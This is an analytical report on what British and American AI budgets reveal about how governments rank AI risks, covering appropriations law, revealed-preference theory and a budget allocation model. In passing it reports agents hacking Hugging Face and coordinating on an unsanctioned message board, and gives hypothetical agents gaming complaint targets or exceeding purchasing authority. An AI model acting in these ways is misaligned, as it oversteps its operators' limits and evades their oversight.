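# What public budgets reveal about how governments rank AI risks

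## What is a budget line, and which AI risks can it address?

A budget line is an amount of money that a government sets aside for a named purpose in a budget document. Governments now have budget lines for many AI-related purposes, including laboratories that test new models, defences against AI-assisted hacking, computing power for companies and export controls on chips. Economists use the term "revealed preference" when they infer what people value from their choices rather than their statements. By the same reasoning, AI budgets might show which dangers governments take most seriously, though this inference holds only under certain conditions.

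Britain shows why it is appealing to read a government's priorities from its budget. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Budget of 28 October had contained one item directly on that subject, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists it beside £165 million for biosecurity and three sums for cyber security (£70 million, £60 million and £24 million). These are all announced amounts, without a stated period. Taken at face value, they show Britain promising about eight times as much for biosecurity and cyber security combined as for keeping AI systems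 under control.

The ratio is uncertain because, in the same Budget, the government also promised £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. This is a mixed line, meaning one that funds work on several risks with no breakdown of how much goes to each. The ratio would fall to two to one if AISI spent all of the money on keeping AI under control, and rise to eleven to one if it spent all of it on defending against hackers and pathogens. Part of the biosecurity money would also help against natural outbreaks, which have nothing to do with AI.

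### Four kinds of risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might clone a teenager's voice and phone her grandparents for money or, on a larger scale, a hostile group might use a model to plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon.

An accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system's failure, including an ordinary error. For example, a clinic's transcription software might drop the word "not" from a doctor's note, so that the patient gets a drug she is allergic to.

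Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Suppose a phone company trains a customer-service agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to close complaints quickly, and the agent learns to close them without solving anything. This differs from the transcription software's failure because the agent is good at what it learned to do, which is not what the company wanted.

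Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. In a small case, a shopkeeper might tell her AI purchasing agent to stop ordering and find that it has opened supplier accounts she has no password for. Misalignment could cause this, but so could a software fault or a criminal who releases a system that nobody can recall. Burnham had a much larger case in mind, AI that improves itself without human direction.

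Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him that day, distinguished between two of these risks. In the transcript Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he spoke of AI giving criminals and adversaries "a new toolkit", and then of companies using AI to improve AI with no humans involved, which he called a new risk of loss of control.

Real events don't always fit into one category. Suppose engineers tell an agent to break into a dummy network they set up as a test target, and the agent goes on to break into a real company. This is an accident, because nobody wanted the harm, and a gap in the barrier around the test network may have let it happen. It is also misalignment if the agent attacked the company in pursuit of something its operators never asked for. It is not misuse, because no person meant to hurt the company, but it would be if an employee had knowingly pointed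 the agent at the real address.

Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days and coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament of several cases, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, in which agents working on tasks from humans took consequential actions that their operators had not intended.

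To a company's security staff, a misaligned AI agent attacking their systems looks much like any other intruder, and many of the defences that would stop it are ones they would buy against criminals anyway. So a budget line for cyber defence also gives some protection against misaligned agents, even if the minister requested the money to address a different risk.

### From announcement to outturn

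Public money passes through six stages between a minister's announcement and a paid invoice. The stages' names and rules differ by country, but the American rules are a useful guide because Congress, the courts and government auditors have spelled them out in unusual detail.

An announcement is not legally binding, so a minister who later drops such a promise faces only political consequences. HM Treasury announced most of the British security items in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget.

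A request is the amount a government asks its legislature for, which the legislature may refuse, cut or raise. In the United States, congressional committees write their own bills after the president's request arrives, which produces a third set of figures, separate from those requested and those enacted. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is a November 2026 draft for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. It is worded and laid out like a statute but has no legal force.

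An appropriation is money that a legislature has approved and an agency may legally commit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, American agencies may use the money only for the purposes Congress specified, and the Antideficiency Act bars them from committing more than they have. The Impoundment Control Act limits the president's power to withhold the money, though Congress can take back unspent funds by passing another law. Appropriations can also have time limits. The Senate draft, for example, would give the International Trade Administration $590 million, of which $102 million would remain available until September 2028.

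Allocation within an agency is the stage that outsiders see least. Congress often votes a lump sum, and the agency decides how to divide it. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains how much freedom the agency has. In the leading case, the Indian Health Service closed a programme for Native American children in the Southwest and moved the money to a nationwide one. The service had repeatedly told Congress about the programme, but no appropriation act had ever mentioned it, and in 1993 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the decision. Committees also write reports explaining what they want a lump sum to pay for, but these do not bind the agency. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture could lawfully spend on existing projects money that committees had intended for new ones. An agency can usually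 give a programme nothing, provided that the law does not make the programme mandatory and the money goes to other authorised purposes.

An AI safety office that appears in a committee's report but not in the statute depends on the goodwill of the agency that houses it. The agency has some reason to cooperate, since ignoring Congress may bring what the Supreme Court called "grave political consequences". Committees also watch how agencies divide the money. In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, for fiscal year 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee asks each agency for an operating plan within 45 days of enactment, as a baseline for checking later shifts.

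A commitment, which American officials call an obligation, is a signed contract or grant. It is the hardest stage to undo. In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled against the government for refusing to pay Native American tribes the full costs it owed them under contracts to run health services. Congress had appropriated enough money without legally restricting its use, so the government could not refuse to pay because it wanted to spend the money on something else, even something important.

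Outturn is what the government actually spent, which it reports after the year closes. It is the best evidence of the six and the last to become available. In Britain it appears in documents such as the annual report and accounts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI. The items in the October 2026 Budget have no outturn yet.

### Ceilings, floors and double counting

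The wording of a spending law can make a figure a maximum or a minimum. In an invented example, a legislature votes $80 million for a standards agency, "of which not more than $10 million" is for model testing. The agency may spend anything from nothing to $10 million on testing and use the rest for its other work. If the law instead says "not less than $10 million", the agency must keep that sum for testing and may add to it. If it spends only $7 million on testing, it cannot use the other $3 million for anything else. GAO treats the meaning of both phrases as settled, but rulings on "shall be available for" have been inconsistent.

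The difference between a ceiling and a floor has decided real disputes. For 2002, Congress let the State Department use "not more than" $34 million of a lump sum for the United Nations Population Fund, and GAO's head concluded that the law did not require the department to give the fund any money. The Senate's 2027 draft sets a ceiling of $294,300 for official entertaining and similar expenses abroad, and a floor of $16.4 million for enforcing trade duties against China. A floor is good evidence that somebody in the legislature wanted the work done, while a ceiling may mean only that somebody feared waste. "Up to" in a press release is also a ceiling, but with no statute behind it.

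Totals over several years also inflate a figure. A government that announces £120 million over four years has promised an average of £30 million a year, which is less than the £40 million a neighbour announces for one year. Even the average can overstate early spending if £90 million of the £120 million falls in the last two years, perhaps after an election.

Governments also announce the same money more than once. Suppose a minister promises £50 million in March, repeats the promise in June and includes it in a £90 million package in October. The headlines add up to £190 million, but the government has promised only £90 million. This seems to have happened with the British fund for home-grown AI companies. At the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, the government promised "up to £500 million" for a Sovereign AI Unit, according to Civil Service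 World's *Spending Review*. According to DSIT's accounts for 2025–26, the unit started work in November 2025 with the same "up to £500 million". The UK Government's plan for the digital and technology sector later described a "£500 million new sovereign venture fund". This is apparently the same money, although the plan dropped the words "up to". The unit's money was also part of the £2 billion that the June 2025 settlement gave the government's AI plan, which included £240 million for AISI.

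Private contributions can also make a public package look larger. If a state pays £30 million for a laboratory and a company adds free use of its models that would cost £50 million at list price, a press release might announce an £80 million investment. Taxpayers would have given only £30 million, and the gift might have cost the company far less than £50 million to provide. The British biosecurity laboratory has a similar arrangement, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, but HM Treasury listed the credits separately from its own £165 million, of which £100 million is for the laboratory.

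### Seven categories of spending

Public money for AI falls into seven broad categories. These are based on what the money buys, because ministers often give several reasons for the same purchase.

| Category | What the money buys |
|---|---|
| Building and adoption | Subsidies, computing power, training and public purchases that help people to make AI or use it |
| Research on or with AI | Grants to scientists who study AI, or who use it to study something else |
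| Competition with rival states and defence | Military AI, export controls, protection of technology from foreign governments |
| Protection against misuse | Cyber defence, detection of biological threats, police work on AI-assisted crime |
| Model testing | Measurement of what a model can do and how it behaves, before or after release |
| Misalignment research | Work on keeping AI systems to the aims that people set and under human control |
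| Regulation and enforcement | Staff who write rules, inspect companies and pursue those that break the rules |

Accidents have no category of their own. Most spending to address them falls under model testing, such as measuring how often a system errs, or under regulation, such as inspecting medical devices that run on AI. This makes the spending hard to see, even where it is substantial.

Some budget lines don't fit the categories well. Britain's new unit for rogue agents will do operational work rather than research, yet the closest category is misalignment research. The Prime Minister's Office gave a single figure, "another £500 million", for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That sum covers at least two categories, so dividing it requires a separate rule.

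The third category belongs in the list because governments describe falling behind as a danger and spend money to avoid it. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said in the Treasury's announcement, which also promised an additional £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. In the United States, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the draft bill, lists $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The money is meant to protect advanced technologies in general, including AI, from foreign adversaries. Without this category, a government that worried more about rival states than about rogue AI would appear to have few worries about AI.

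Almost any subsidy to a domestic industry can be presented as a security measure, so this report sorts spending by what it buys. When the Sovereign AI Fund buys a share in an ordinary start-up, the money counts as building and adoption. In November 2026 the same fund joined a second public fund in backing Agon, a British firm that makes autonomous defence systems, and that investment counts as defence (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, 2026).

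## When does spending show what a government fears?

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* explains that he wanted to tell from a shopper's purchases whether a change in prices had left her better off. Other economists explained purchases by utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody can observe. According to *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson hoped to replace utility with a theory based only on what can be observed. A government's fears are as hard to observe as a shopper's satisfaction, and ministers often have reasons to exaggerate or play them down.

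### What a revealing choice requires

A consumer who chooses one bundle of goods when another was available reveals that she prefers the first, according to *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019). A family that spends £9,000 on a used car shows that it preferred the car to anything else it could have bought for £9,000 or less. The choice doesn't show what the family thinks of a £30,000 car.

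Spending shows what a government fears only when its budget is fixed, its choice is free and the prices are known. If the budget can grow, the government may not have given anything up. If someone else restricted the choice, the purchase may reflect that person's wishes. And an observer who doesn't know the prices can't tell which alternatives the government could have afforded.

Samuelson also proposed a test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference. A buyer who chooses one bundle over another when both are affordable should not, on another occasion, choose the second when the first is affordable. Suppose a town council has £200,000, fire inspectors cost £50,000 each and flood barriers cost £25,000 each. The council picks three inspectors and two barriers, though it could have had two inspectors and four barriers for the same money. The next year inspectors and barriers cost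 £40,000 each, and the council spends its whole £240,000 budget on two inspectors and four barriers, though the previous year's choice would have cost only £200,000. The council has failed the test, so no single fixed ranking can explain both decisions. Its priorities may have changed after a flood, or an election may have brought in new councillors.

Households often fail tests of this kind, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand note, and economists have responded with models in which several people with different tastes bargain over the money. Similarly, a government's finance ministry, spending departments and legislature want different things and bargain over the budget, so it may contain a ranking of risks that none of them holds.

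Governments only partly satisfy Samuelson's conditions. A department with a multi-year settlement, as in Britain, has a nearly fixed budget, but a treasury can borrow or raise taxes. If it borrows £40 million for a new security unit, no other programme loses money, so the decision shows only that ministers thought the unit was worth the debt. Ministers' choices are also limited, because contracts signed by their predecessors and minimum spending set by law already commit much of the budget.

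Knowing the price of reducing a risk is the hardest condition to meet. A minister can find out the salary of a safety researcher, but she can't look up the cost of making a catastrophe 1% less likely. American counter-terrorism had the same problem after the attacks of September 2001. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) found only one published numerical estimate of how far a measure reduced risk in the Department of Homeland Security's reports. The department often ranked possible targets by adding a score of up to 80 for vulnerability and consequences to a score of up to 20 for the likelihood of attack. A vulnerable, important building could therefore get protection even if nobody was likely to attack it. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, so adding the scores could produce a ranking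 that had little to do with expected harm.

Economists have inferred the priorities of public bodies from their choices. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1976) used the freeway routes that California's Division of Highways chose to infer its decision rule, including the weight it gave to indirect costs and benefits. The rule describes how the division behaved, and no official need have had it in mind. Likewise, a claim that a government "fears" one AI risk more than another is best understood as a summary of how it acts.

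### How budgets change from year to year

The shopper in Samuelson's theory of revealed preference starts each trip with an empty basket, but a government starts with last year's budget. A government's spending is therefore weaker evidence of what it fears, even when it is free to spend as it chooses.

In the classic account, *Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that government decides who gets what through a political process, not an economic one. Officials can't compare the value of every programme with that of every other each year, because there are too many facts and too many people with different values. They treat last year's amount as a base, which nobody has to justify again, and argue over a small increase or cut. Political scientists call this incrementalism.

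If two budget lines grow by the same percentage each year, the ratio between them stays the same, whatever ministers learn about the two risks. For example, if lines of £10 million and £100 million both grow by 4% a year, after ten years they stand at about £14.8 million and £148 million, which is still a ratio of one to ten. A risk that had no line at the start still has none, because a percentage increase on zero is zero.

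Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, compared this model with American government spending from 1791 to 2010. They found three periods, separated by wars or economic collapse, in which the model held in pure form and spending grew exponentially.

Budgets for particular policies also combine long stability with sudden change. In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a theory of this pattern, punctuated equilibrium, from case studies of subjects such as nuclear energy and pesticides. Policy mostly moved in small steps, but now and then a new idea gained momentum and commitments shifted quickly. They argued that legislators and officials can consider only a few subjects at a time, so they leave most budgets alone and may overcorrect when a neglected problem finally gets their attention. In *A General Empirical Law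 of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found one general pattern of budget change across several countries. They think its form probably comes from how people and organisations process information, while its exact parameters vary with each country's institutions.

The 2009 "law" was a power law, a distribution in which very large changes are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. Jones has since become more careful about the mathematics. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020), he, Fatke and Breunig warned that the usual graphs can mislead researchers into seeing power laws where there are none. This is a reason to doubt the precise formula, but the argument about attention doesn't depend on it.

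A budget line that has risen by 3% a year for a decade is weak evidence of what a government fears, since it may show only that nobody reviewed it. A line that triples in one year, or is entirely new, shows that somebody with power did consider the subject. Even then, the size of the increase depends partly on how long the subject had been overlooked.

### The same fears with two different budgets

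Even if a government avoids all these problems by setting its budget from scratch, considering every risk and spending its money as well as possible, its spending shares can still give the wrong ranking, as a small model shows.

The government has a budget B to divide among several risks. If it spends nothing on a risk, the expected harm is D. If it spends £s million, the expected harm falls to D·exp(−ks), where k measures how easily money reduces the risk. Each extra £1 million removes about 4% of the remaining harm if k = 0.04, and about 1% if k = 0.01.

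An extra £1 million on a risk therefore prevents harm of about D·k·exp(−ks), an amount that shrinks as spending grows. If this amount is larger for one risk than for another, the government can prevent more harm by moving money to the first risk. Moving money no longer helps when D·k·exp(−ks) is equal for all funded risks and every unfunded risk offers a smaller return on its first pound.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government fears misalignment twice as much as misuse (D = 200 against D = 100) but believes that money works four times as well against misuse (k = 0.04 against k = 0.01). The first £1 million prevents harm of about 4 if spent on misuse (100 × 0.04) and about 2 if spent on misalignment (200 × 0.01). The government therefore funds only misuse until the return there has halved, which happens when exp(−0.04s) = 0.5, at about £17.3 million. If its budget is only £17 million,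 it spends all of it on misuse.

With £100 million, the returns must be equal:

4·exp(−0.04s) = 2·exp(−0.01(100 − s))

Here s is spending on misuse. Taking logarithms gives 0.05s = 1 + ln 2, so s is about £34 million, and misalignment gets the other £66 million.

| Budget | Misuse | Misalignment | Harm left from misuse | Harm left from misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £17m | £17m | £0 | 51 | 200 |
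| £46m | £23m | £23m | 40 | 159 |
| £100m | £34m | £66m | 26 | 103 |

The government has the same fears in all three rows. An observer who saw only the £17 million budget would conclude that it cared only about misuse, while one who saw only the £46 million budget would conclude that it cared about both risks equally. So a risk's share of spending does not by itself show how the government ranks it.

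If the observer knew the true values of k, she could work out from the £100 million budget that the government fears misalignment twice as much as misuse. But if she wrongly assumed that both risks had k = 0.02, she would conclude from the £17 million budget that the government feared misalignment at most 0.7 times as much as misuse. Nobody has measured k for AI risks. Moreover, the inference depends on the value that ministers believe, and two ministers with the same fears may disagree about whether researchers can do anything useful with the money.

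In this model, funding for a risk that is hard to reduce is good evidence of fear, because D must be high to make up for a low k, but a lack of funding for such a risk is poor evidence of indifference. Changes in spending over time are also evidence of changes in fear if the budget and the prospects of the research stay the same. If the government with £100 million came to fear misalignment twice as much as before (D = 400), it would move £14 million from misuse to misalignment, which would then get £80 million of the budget.

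In practice, shares of spending are harder to interpret because some budget lines reduce two risks at once, as cyber defence does, and a new laboratory may achieve nothing until it has a building and staff.

### Studies that read rankings from spending

Tengs and colleagues at Harvard made the best-known attempt to compare spending on many risks in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They used published American economic analyses to calculate the net cost per year of life saved for 587 measures that reduce the chance of early death. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

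These figures do not necessarily show that Americans would pay nearly 150 times as much to save a year of life from poison as from illness. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and her supervisor, John Graham, estimated that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving the same money to cheaper measures, and Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder".

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, replied that much of the money had never been spent. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study. Nobody had even proposed the most expensive measure in the first study, which was to control chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of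 life saved. The agency had often rejected measures because they cost too much, so their high costs showed its restraint. Tengs answered that experts thought some unregulated firms might have adopted the controls anyway. Heinzerling considered this implausible, because such controls cost firms a great deal and mostly benefit other people.

Her other objections were about what the studies counted. They included no benefit from preventing nonfatal illnesses or protecting ecosystems. They also reduced future benefits by 5% a year, so the last year of life saved for a 35-year-old, 42 years later, counted as about an eighth of a year. This undervalues cancer prevention, because cancer mostly strikes late in life. The studies also left out military spending, which governments justify as protecting lives. Leaving it out would distort a ranking of AI risks too.

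The objection about unimplemented rules weakens the 60,200 figure more than it weakens the medians, which still describe what various options would cost. But neither shows what the government was willing to pay. To learn that, an observer needs to know which options officials accepted and which they refused.

Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, studied both the asbestos products the EPA banned and those it chose to allow. In 1985 the agency announced that it intended to ban asbestos in 39 products, and it later estimated the costs and the number of cancer cases avoided for 31 of them. It banned asbestos drum-brake linings for one part of the market, at $100,000 per case avoided, and allowed asbestos diaphragms, where a ban would have cost $10.8 billion per case. Using a statistical model of these decisions, Van Houtven and Cropper estimated that the agency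 became more likely to allow a product than to ban it once the cost passed about $49 million per cancer case avoided, in 1989 dollars. They compared this with wage evidence that workers in dangerous jobs accept about $5 million in extra pay per expected death.

This threshold describes the agency better than a list of its costliest rules. Such a list could have included the ban on asbestos in automatic transmission parts, at $500 million per cancer case avoided. But that ban would have cost only $200,000 in total, and its cost per case was so high because the parts caused almost no cancer.

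Van Houtven and Cropper also found that a threshold can change when fears do not. Until 1987, the EPA's decisions on cancer-causing air pollutants such as benzene and arsenic implied a value of about $15 million per cancer case avoided. Then a federal court ruled that the agency had wrongly considered costs and must first reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The implied value rose to more than $200 million, except where the most exposed person already faced a lifetime risk below 1 in 10,000, where it stayed at about $15 million. Van Houtven and Cropper tested whether the shift had begun before the ruling and found that it had not, so the cause was presumably the ruling rather than greater fear of the pollutants among the agency's staff.

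Firms and their customers paid for most of these rules, so little of the cost appeared in the EPA's own budget. A government can act strongly on a fear through regulation while spending very little public money.

Mueller and Stewart, a political scientist and an engineer, calculated that by 2009 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than in 2001, in 2010 dollars, counting intelligence and federal, state and local government. They attributed nearly all of the increase to fear of terrorism. This reading is fairly convincing because the increase followed a shock, had a stated purpose and didn't extend to similar dangers. Federal spending against fraud and violent crime had not risen in the same way, and by 2008 homeland security cost $15 billion more than all federal work on crime.

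They then asked what the spending would have to achieve to be worthwhile. Their formula multiplies the probability of a successful attack by the losses it would cause and by the share of risk that the security measures remove. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed 50% of the risk, and that the new money removed another 45%. An attack that causes $100 million of damage is large compared with most terrorist attacks outside war zones. To justify $75 billion a year, the new measures would have to address 1,667 attacks of that size annually, or more than four a day, since 1,667 × $100 million × 0.45 is about $75 billion. The researchers concluded that the spending was excessive.

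The same table contains the best reply to Mueller and Stewart. If a nuclear explosion in a crowded city would cost $5 trillion, the new spending would break even by guarding against one such attack every 30 years. An official who put the annual chance of such an attack at 5% would calculate a net benefit of $38 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart think such beliefs come largely from what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect, the habit of concentrating on a terrible outcome and ignoring how unlikely it is. They may well be right, but spending alone doesn't show whether an official fears many small attacks or a single huge one. The problem is worse for AI, because the feared events range from everyday fraud to humanity losing control of its machines, and there are no decades of attack records to compare those fears with.

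### Evidence that tells more than shares

Cuts often reveal more than growth, because they restore the fixed budget that Samuelson's method requires. When a department's total is rising, it can give every programme more without deciding which matters least. When the total falls, it has to decide, unless it cuts every programme by the same percentage, which reveals nothing about its priorities. If a department that must save 10% leaves model testing untouched and halves its grants for start-ups, it has shown that it valued the testing more at that moment.

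A budget line can survive cuts even when officials do not value it, so it helps to check why it survived. Officials often cut whatever is easiest to stop, such as unsigned grants, and keep paying for contracts they would rather end. A legal spending minimum may also protect a programme that its own agency dislikes, in which case its survival reflects the legislature's preference. The strongest evidence of an agency's priorities is a line that it could easily have cut but chose to keep.

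A government also doesn't always cut spending first on the risk it fears least. In the model above, suppose the budget falls from £100 million to £46 million. Spending on misalignment falls by £43 million and spending on misuse by only £11 million, although the government still fears misalignment twice as much. It cuts where each lost pound does the least damage, which depends on how well the money works. Cutting a budget line first therefore shows that officials expected little harm from losing the last part of it. Eliminating the line shows they thought even its first pound was worth less than the alternatives.

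How a government spends extra money also shows its priorities, because new money reflects a recent decision, while average spending reflects decades of old ones. If a finance minister finds an unexpected £50 million and spends £30 million of it on cyber defence, she has chosen cyber defence over other available uses. The evidence is stronger when the rejected options are public, as they were with asbestos. Finance ministries rarely publish the bids they refuse, but in the United States an observer can compare the president's request with the final law. An increase above the request shows that legislators wanted to spend more on something than the president did, particularly if they took the money from another budget line.

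Spending also has to be new to show what a government fears. A minister who moves an existing team into a new unit has given the team a new name without spending more.

We can sometimes learn more from the stated purpose of spending than from the amount. In Britain's October 2026 Budget, the £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit is easier to interpret than the £120 million for AISI, because the AISI money covers more than one purpose.

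Descriptions can also make a programme sound more important than it is, because departments learn which words attract money. Nearly half of American federal spending on homeland security went to protecting what the department called critical infrastructure and key resources, but Mueller and Stewart argued that losing much of that infrastructure would have caused only minor inconvenience. A stated purpose deserves more weight when it limits what the agency can do, as when a law sets a minimum amount to be spent on it, than when it appears only in a minister's speech.

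## What does the United States pay for?

The United States has no single AI budget. Congress funds AI through several bills each year, usually as part of larger sums for whole agencies, and the White House announces its AI priorities in plans and orders that provide no funding. The US fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends, so "2027" in a budget figure means the twelve months that began on 1 October 2026.

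### The announced priorities

The Trump administration presents AI mainly as a contest between countries. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." "Super intelligence", or SI, is the president's preferred term for AI in general, not only for systems smarter than people.

The fullest statement of policy is America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the 2027 budget, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Misuse comes under the third pillar, where the plan assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test advanced models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

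The plan also recommends research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness, including a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This is the part of the plan most closely related to misalignment, but the plan justifies it on the grounds that the armed forces can't easily rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. Officials could support the research for that reason alone, without worrying about losing control of AI.

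In 2026 the White House added an executive order on "frontier security". Its page mentions that order only in passing but describes three others in detail. They cover AI for science, faster permits for data centres and exports of American technology.

Worry about losing control of AI became more visible in the autumn. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, Trump responded to alarming accounts of AI systems eluding their makers' control by asking leading companies in September to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. On 4 October, the week after meeting their leaders, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The White House has also said he commissioned a report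 on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

A voluntary pact costs taxpayers almost nothing, so it would barely show up in a budget however worried the president was. Regulation can also cost a government little, but a voluntary pact is weaker evidence of fear than a binding rule would be, because companies can leave the pact but have to obey the rule.

### CAISI's money for 2026

CAISI is the main American office for model testing. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute.

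Trump signed the law funding NIST for fiscal year 2026 on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into that year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The explanatory statement that House and Senate negotiators issued with the law provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI on "research, standards, and testing", as quoted in *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis by the budget news service Federal Budget IQ.

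So Congress set a minimum for NIST's total AI spending and a maximum for CAISI's, without guaranteeing CAISI any particular share. NIST could have obeyed both instructions by spending $3 million on CAISI and $52 million on its other AI work. Spending $15 million on CAISI and $40 million on the other work would have met the minimum but exceeded the maximum.

Committee statements don't normally bind an agency, but Congress directed agencies to follow this one and barred them from cutting the programmes it listed without the appropriations committees' approval.

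The same NIST account contained $405.3 million for one-off projects that individual members of Congress had requested, about forty times CAISI's maximum. A member who wins a laboratory for a local university can take credit for it at home, but model testing isn't tied to any one district. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much legislators feared AI relative to how much they valued those projects.

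Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, nonetheless drew conclusions from the 2026 law. "Budgets are a statement of priorities," he said, and he thought the new money showed both parties "prioritizing American leadership on AI". In April 2026, ARI and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to go above the $55 million and the $10 million. Their letter named interpretability, testing and security, but its main argument was also competitiveness.

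### The 2027 request

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise NIST's AI funding from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, with nearly all of the increase going to CAISI. The House Science Committee puts CAISI's new total at $27 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), two NIST officials, put it at $28 million in their presentation *NIST Budget Update*.

The $17.0 million increase has two parts, which probably explain the gap. NIST requests $16.053 million to expand CAISI and $0.947 million for "adjustments" to the 2026 base. Gates and Szakal start from $11.0 million for CAISI in 2026 and add the whole $17.0 million to get $28.0 million. Adding only the $16.053 million gives $27.05 million, which the committee could have rounded down.

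That doesn't explain why the starting point is $11.0 million when Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million. NIST may have already added the $0.947 million to the $10 million and rounded up. If so, the $28 million figure counts the adjustments twice, and the correct figure is $27 million. Either way, CAISI would get at least about two and a half times its 2026 budget, and the rest of NIST's AI work would stay at roughly $45 million.

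NIST would use about $11 million of the new CAISI money to evaluate American and foreign AI systems for their "performance capabilities, vulnerabilities, and national security threats". Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Gates and Szakal add that CAISI would test commercial systems for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, analyse leading Chinese models and assess how fast AI is advancing. NIST's overall aims include "global adoption of American AI" and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

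These purposes explicitly cover misuse and competition with China, but not AI systems that pursue their own aims or escape human control. NIST did not request the money to address that danger, but the tests might still detect some of it, since a model that can help a criminal break into a network may also be able to break into one unprompted.

The $5 million doesn't fit well into any of the four kinds of risk. The concern seems to be that a model might suppress lawful opinions or favour its makers' politics, which could happen without a hacker or malfunction. The money is almost a third of the budget increase for the country's main AI testing office.

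The request would also add 34 staff positions for AI work, or one for every $500,000 of new money, so much of the increase would presumably pay for things other than salaries, such as computing time.

CAISI's increase is more striking because most of NIST would shrink. The administration wanted to cut the agency from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million, although about two-thirds of that reduction would come from not repeating the one-off projects. Funding for measurement and standards work on biotechnology would fall by $19.0 million to $38.0 million, and funding for quantum research would fall by $28.0 million to $62.0 million. A federal programme that helps small manufacturers, which has a 2026 budget of $175 million, would close.

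The biotechnology cut shows that the administration preferred AI to two other technologies it also calls critical. It doesn't show that officials stopped worrying about biological weapons. That budget line mostly supports industry with measurements and standards, and in the same year NIST wanted CAISI to take on more work on biological threats.

A budget line that grows while its neighbours shrink is normally good evidence of priority, but the evidence is weaker when the cuts are only proposed. For 2026 the president had asked Congress to cut science agencies by between 24% and 57%, and Congress largely refused. If the White House expects Congress to refuse again, it can offset a proposed increase with cuts it doesn't expect to happen. The extra $16 million for CAISI shows that the administration wanted more testing, but shows less about what it would have given up to get it.

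### What Congress has done with the request

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested and, as the committee's Democrats point out, $119 million less than in 2026. If House members wanted to give CAISI its full increase, the money would have to come from the rest of NIST.

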